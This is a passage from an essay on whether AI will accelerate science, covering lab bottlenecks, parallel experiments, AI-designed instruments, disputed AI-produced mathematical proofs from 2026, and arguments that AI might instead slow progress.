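They also argue that slow fields do not limit overall progress, because overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics stopped advancing, fast enough advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for it. That is true of an average, but people care which fields advance. The last hundred years gave people penicillin and jet aircraft, so a decade with a century's worth of theorems but no new drugs would look very different from those hundred years at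 ten times the speed.

Many delays in biomedical research are man-made. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman argues that the field's main bottlenecks are physical, institutional and human, such as the 12 to 18 months it takes to obtain a grant. Governments could shorten that wait, but a study of whether a drug prevents disease over five years will still take at least five years.

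### Parallel experiments, simulation and automated laboratories

AI could reduce the waiting by running experiments side by side. Suppose solving a problem takes six experiments of a month each, and each experiment has two possible results, which determine the next experiment. Done in sequence, they take six months. But only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 experiments could ever be needed, so a laboratory that ran them all at once would have the answer after a month, at about ten times the cost.

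Running experiments in parallel works only if researchers can list the possible results beforehand and no experiment needs a physical product of an earlier one, such as a new strain of mice. It would not have helped Jocelyn Bell discover pulsars, because nobody had listed them as a possible result. It therefore speeds up work on known questions more than it speeds up the unexpected discoveries that Dyson thought new tools produce.

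Simulation can sometimes replace experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. They expect simulations to help in materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. But AlphaFold learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, which took decades of laboratory work to measure. Many other questions in biology, such as what causes a particular side effect, have no comparable archive. Where experimenters have not yet collected the data or worked out the equations, there is little to base a simulation on.

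A philosopher writing in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* objects more generally that AI models do not learn directly from the real world but depend on people to describe it. This is less true of an AI that controls a laboratory. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, using AI to choose recipes and interpret the results. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had not made any new materials. In many cases the software seemed to have mistaken known compounds with disordered atoms for new, ordered ones. The robots had saved a great deal of time, but in this case the interpretation of the results was less reliable than the lab work.

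### Instruments designed by AI

If Krauss is right that new tools set the pace of discovery, AI could help science most by inventing tools, as Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026) suggests. The physicist Mario Krenn has worked for years on using AI this way. His program Melvin designed quantum experiments, and he has since extended the approach to other areas of physics. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), he says that the space of all possible experiments contains "a fantastic new microscope or gravitational wave detector" at some random location.

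In 2025, Krenn and two physicists from the LIGO project published new gravitational-wave detector designs found by a computer search. The best could observe up to fifty times the volume of space that the leading human design could, which means reaching about 3.7 times as far. At first, the physicists did not understand why some of the designs worked so well.

The search was possible because known equations describe how lasers and mirrors behave, so a computer can test a design without building it. A search like this covers only arrangements of parts that somebody already understands. No search in 1890 could have found X-ray diffraction, because Röntgen had not yet discovered X-rays. If the most powerful tools depend on newly discovered effects, AI systems that design tools will also have to wait for those discoveries.

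Building an instrument also takes time. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and the upgraded version detected its first gravitational waves in 2015. Faster design would have shortened only part of those 21 years. Small tools are more promising because their first versions are often cheap. An automated workshop could build and test thousands of prototypes, and it would also record the failures that Krauss's lists leave out.

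### Results in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for the effect of fast thinking because it needs almost no experiments. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 September the company published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions.

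OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 math problems on 6 October. The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the company had tried roughly 4,000 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

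By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries about those without Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after release because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

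A Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows from the assumptions in the code, but people still have to check that the code describes the right problem. If the assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem.

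On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the Lean version of the proof on 10 November, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem excludes.

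In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, obtained with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, adds that researchers have since verified the proof but doesn't say who they were or how they checked it.

These results show that knowledge and capability can advance separately. Physicists already calculated with Yang–Mills theory to extraordinary precision, so a proof that it exists adds knowledge but hardly changes what they can do. Edward Witten, who helped write the prize problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. By contrast, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture made the number theorist Dongryul Kim's own work simpler, but he told the *Financial Times* that he did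 not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru. If the proof is correct, he can use it even if no one understands it, much as engineers used the steam engine before Carnot.

Most of what is known about these proofs suggests that AI is good at finishing work that people began. The Yang–Mills proof extends methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten thinks the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is probably far from a solution. Woit later looked through the released manuscripts and, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, found few of the new ideas he thinks the subject needs. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis also relies on structures that people built. In Kuhn's terms this is normal science, even if mathematicians had failed to solve some of the puzzles for more than a century.

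### Results in biology and AI research

The evidence from biology is thinner. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen research group said it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group's account is right, it did much of the slow work before Claude was involved, and Claude may have shortened only the last part.

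A similar dispute surrounds the Navier–Stokes result. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had seen their data and used their ideas, and that the company denies this. When researchers share unfinished work with an AI system, it is hard to tell from the result how much the system could have done alone.

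The software scenario depends on whether AI can do AI research. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. When one case was repeated with an OpenAI model, the outcome was similar. The test covered only two cases, and stronger models have appeared since, but it suggests that writing the code was not the hardest part.

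Choosing good questions may be harder. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* argues that today's systems lack the "taste" for this because they know little of the wider context in which questions arise. But Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because the problems were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question from *Scientific American* about this.

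### Whether AI could slow science

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI could increase the output of papers while slowing progress. Their reasoning was roughly this:

1. Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but progress has been constant or slowing by the available measures.
2. So a shortage of papers is not what holds science back.
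3. AI makes papers easier to produce, and it also makes errors easier to produce and harder to find.
4. AI can make good predictions without a good theory, so scientists may keep a flawed theory for longer.

They compare speeding up paper-writing with AI to widening a road when the delay is at a tollbooth. For their last point, they cite ancient astronomers, who kept the Earth at the centre of the universe and improved their predictions by adding more circles to the paths of the planets. With a modern neural network, these astronomers could have made even better predictions, and would have had less reason to look for another theory.

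Keyon Vafa and colleagues found something similar in a 2025 experiment. They trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted them accurately. When they then trained it to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one dataset to another. Newton's law, by contrast, also applies to a spacecraft that nobody has launched yet. However, this was a small model trained only on orbits, and a system trained on physics textbooks has already been given Newton's law.

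The first step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends partly on contested evidence, such as the falling disruption index. The October manuscripts better illustrate their concern about a flood of papers. If one mathematician took a month to review each manuscript carefully, all 722 would take sixty years. But AI can also help with the checking. In mathematics, Lean already checks proofs much faster than people can, and AI systems can help check whether the Lean code states the right problem. Biology has no equivalent, because checking a claim about cells usually means doing another experiment.

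Their argument also counts against the three scenarios to different degrees. Robots can multiply without new scientific papers, and developers can improve AI software without a theory of why it works. The argument counts much more against the compressed century, which needs discoveries reliable enough for later ones to build on.

AI systems might do that building themselves, and then human confusion would mainly slow down humans. There is already a small example among the October manuscripts, where two of the three that OpenAI withdrew relied on a construction from the third, so the same sign error undermined all three.
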